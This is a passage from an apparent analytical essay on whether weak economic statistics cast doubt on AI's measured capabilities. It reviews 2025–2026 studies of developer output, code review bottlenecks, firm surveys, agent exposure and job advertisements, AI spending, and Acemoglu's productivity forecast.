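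He and colleagues obtained the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. (This figure comes from the 564 developers with at least three active months.)

AI may have caused only part of that increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other changes by comparing them with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI. The rest came with accumulated use, as the slow-adoption explanation predicts, although productive developers also accumulate use faster, so some of the link may reflect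 productivity increasing AI use.

Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low, because the methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

It is also unclear whether better models helped. He and colleagues tried to measure a jump in output after each major model release, then repeated the calculation for August 2025, when there was no release. They found as large an effect for August as for the real releases. Developers were using AI more every month, so the study can't separate the benefit of more use from the benefit of higher-scoring models.

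When managers make a number a target, people may find ways to raise it without doing more work. The developers here probably produced more, though. Their median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests they weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller ones, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues have no measure of what the extra code was worth.

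The reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

This is a bottleneck at a later stage, and the company got past it largely by checking less by hand. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

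The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Such an unusually favourable case is useful here because if benchmark scores reflected little practical usefulness, even this company should have gained little.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

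| What they counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage with equal weights (the weights are invented here), this gives

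output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code rises 2.8-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. After that first increase in code, almost all further growth in output has to come from the people who review and release the code, or from AI that can take over their work.

However, some of the steep fall in the table comes from how output is measured. AI often writes long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines doesn't mean 17 times as much work. Counting releases can miss extra work, because a team that releases monthly may put twice as much into each version. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they started a demanding project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and found no similar effect for coding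 tools without AI, which makes this less of a worry.

They then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps don't reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps, so better software wouldn't necessarily raise total use much.

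This evidence doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains may be. Still, a prediction from the coding benchmarks that the world would soon have several times as much useful software would have been wrong so far, and the main reason doesn't seem to be that AI can't write code.

### What firms report

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, up from about 5% in February 2024, and firms expected the share to reach 21% within six months. Other surveys report much higher figures, such as McKinsey's 88% of organisations in 2025. The figures depend on how the question is worded and how much weight is given to small firms, which make up most businesses but employ a much smaller share of workers.

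For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them, so they were probably real executives, unlike some respondents to paid online surveys. About 69% of the firms used AI. But 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

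The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which helps explain this result. Even if AI let them do three hours' work in that time, they would save only 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The survey also covered a period that was mostly over before agents became common. And an executive who sees sales per employee rise by 1% can't easily tell whether AI was responsible, so the "no effect" answers may include many small effects.

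Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance executives in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and got a slightly more positive result. They estimate that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025. The two surveys are compatible, since the average gain would be about 0.6% if 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained 5% each.

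When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about productivity, they reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think the revenue will come later, as it did with earlier technologies. The executives may also have been too optimistic. Either a delay or optimism would produce this difference, so it is weak evidence for both.

A rise in a firm's revenue also isn't always a gain for the economy. The gains in this survey were mainly associated with better products and better ways of reaching customers. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per employee rises while the rival's falls.

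The finance executives' reasons for not investing in AI included immature technology and uncertain capabilities, as well as privacy and untrained staff. Some firms may therefore be slow to adopt AI because it doesn't yet work well enough for them. If so, weak numbers that result from slow adoption are still partly evidence that the scores overstate what AI can do.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's ability with its use in nine occupations and found that an agent could complete more of the work than people were using AI for. But the design is weak. The same model wrote the test scenarios, did the tasks, and simulated the software tools and the user. The evidence of use came from public conversations with much older models, which exaggerates the gap between ability and use. The agent also got only about 60% of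 the individual tool calls right, so someone would have had to check even its good results.

### Agents and job advertisements

The executives answered just as the use of agents began to grow rapidly. On OpenRouter, a service that gives paying users access to hundreds of models, responses that end with the model using a tool accounted for 8.5% of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues used these figures to look for an effect on hiring.

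They couldn't see which firms used agents, so they inferred it from share prices. For each firm, they measured over 26 weeks how much its shares tended to rise in weeks when agent use on OpenRouter grew quickly, after adjusting for the overall stock market. They treated firms whose shares rose more in those weeks as more exposed to agents. They then matched 1,784 listed firms to 34.8 million job advertisements.

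Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. To better test whether exposure caused the slower growth, Borri and colleagues fixed each firm's exposure at its level just before the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the release, advertising didn't differ significantly between more and less exposed firms. Over the next six months, the more exposed firms had 4.73% lower growth. Advertisements for senior jobs didn't decline significantly, and advertised wages didn't fall.

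This is a clever way around the lack of data on what firms do, but share prices are a noisy substitute. Each estimate uses at most 26 weeks of data, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The more exposed firms later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings, by 1.39 percentage points from an average of 5.5%, which weakly supports the measure.

The difference in job advertising was largest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and had shrunk to about 5.4% by June, although the use of agents on OpenRouter grew 13-fold in those months. If agents were directly replacing workers, the difference should probably have grown. This isn't decisive, because the monthly estimates are imprecise and the exposure figures were getting old. Firms may also have stopped advertising jobs before any agent was doing the work, because they expected agents to do it.

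Even if the result holds, employers can post fewer job advertisements without employing fewer workers, and neither count measures output. The study is still evidence that agents are starting to matter to some employers, which couldn't have shown up in the executives' answers from the previous winter.

### What buyers pay

AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures of output. Optimists take this as proof that AI is useful, since firms don't usually pay for things that don't work.

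Spending on AI varies widely between firms. At the software company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in all of 2026, and the median small firm $357. The software company was therefore spending more than twice as much per developer in a month as the median firm of either size planned to spend per employee in a year. This fits the slow-adoption explanation well. It also means that fast-growing revenue is compatible with weak economic statistics, because a small number of heavy users can produce a great deal of revenue.

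But revenue measures what buyers are willing to pay for AI rather than what they produce with it. At the same company, AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, so its AI bill grew far faster than its output. Some buyers are experimenting, and others are buying because a manager has announced a target. When a firm buys AI as a service, national accounts treat the spending as a cost of production. If the firm pays an AI company $1 million and produces no more than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by roughly as much as the firm's falls.

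Revenue can also understate the benefit. A user who would have paid $500 for something that costs $20 gains $480 that isn't recorded in anyone's accounts.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu has made one of the most cautious forecasts of what AI will do for the economy. It concerns total factor productivity, the amount the economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital, and comes down to one multiplication:

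gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

If AI affects 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and lowers the cost of those tasks by 14.4% on average, the total gain over ten years is about 0.66% (0.046 × 0.144), or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu regards this as an upper limit. It would be too small to notice in national statistics. According to Windows on Theory, American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, during which electrification, the car and the internet arrived.

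The result depends heavily on the two inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Gain with a 14.4% saving | Gain with a 30% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 15% |

Benchmarks can only partly inform the share of tasks, because a task counts only if AI can do it and firms find it worthwhile to hand it over within the ten years. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of American GDP. If firms used AI for all of that work at Acemoglu's average saving, the gain would be about 1.4%. A win-or-tie rate of 74% makes a large share of tasks more plausible than it was when AI could only write short texts, but it doesn't show how many firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for them.

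Windows on Theory draws a bolder link between benchmarks and the share of tasks that AI can do. It assumes that the share of a job's tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time, so half as many tasks take over two hours as take over one. Every doubling of AI's time horizon would then halve the share of tasks it can't do. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from doing half of the tasks to 97% in two years. The post calls the assumption very rough and not really justified. It also leaves out adoption, and past automation spread slowly and steadily.

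Acemoglu's critics mostly think that his inputs are too small or that he leaves out important benefits. Briggs and Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity for ten years, about 16% in total. A larger share of tasks can't explain the whole difference. With a saving of 14.4%, even affecting every task in the economy would give only 14.4%. To reach 16%, the savings must be larger too, or the gains must come from elsewhere. (Labour productivity can also rise because workers get more equipment, so the two forecasts don't measure quite the same thing.)

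Larger savings are plausible. Demirer and colleagues report that most studies have found that AI raises productivity at particular tasks by 15% to 50%, and nearly all of those studies tested early tools. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues supports the critics on the missing benefits. It found that productivity gains were more closely connected with improving products and reaching customers, which are not cost savings on existing tasks, than with cutting labour costs. The largest omission may be research. If AI helps scientists find new ideas, it could raise productivity even in industries that hardly use AI.

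Acemoglu's defenders can reasonably reply that the tasks AI can't do limit the total gain, as they did for the office worker in the previous section. Windows on Theory puts software at about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add only about 2%. Cognitive work is perhaps 30% of the economy, so automating all of it would add at most about 43% (1 / 0.7 is about 1.43). That gain would be huge, but it requires AI to do whole jobs.

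The 0.66% is therefore a reasonable estimate if AI continues to affect few tasks and save a modest amount on each. Both conditions are assumptions behind the estimate, so it isn't evidence that they will hold or that AI is weak.

### Whether weak statistics are evidence against AI's abilities

In software, the evidence best fits the explanation, of the three, that gains are held up after the code is written. Heavy AI users produce much more code, reviewers struggle to keep up, and releases grow far less than commits. Scores probably overstate ability too, as METR's study of patches suggests. But that is unlikely to be the main explanation, because one company merged twice as many changes without reversing a larger share of them.

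In the rest of the economy, shallow use is enough to explain most of the weak results so far. An AI that executives use for 1.5 hours a week can't do much for national productivity, however capable it is. These surveys can't easily show why use is shallow, because habits that are slow to change, lack of training and AI's real shortcomings would all produce similar results.

Weak statistics are therefore poor evidence about capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is much less capable at work than its scores suggest. She puts the chance of weak statistics at 95% if that is true, and still at 85% if it is false, because few firms use AI deeply. Weak statistics should then raise her estimate only from 50% to 53%.

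These figures are much better evidence against predictions of rapid economic change. Nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI, which counts against any prediction made in 2023 that it would transform most firms' output within three years. A high benchmark score was never enough to support that prediction, and the time adoption takes helps explain why it failed without making it right.

Slow adoption also becomes a weaker excuse as firms use AI more. Suppose our pessimist instead saw firms that had used AI heavily for years, had cleared the delays in review, and were still producing no more than before. If she expected to see that 90% of the time when AI is weak and 20% of the time when it isn't, her probability that AI is weak should rise from 50% to 82%. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the three years to about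 the end of 2028, and those in the United States expect 2.25%. These forecasts are modest, and most of the executives had seen no effect when they made them. If heavy users fall short of even these forecasts, slow adoption will no longer be a good answer to the pessimists.
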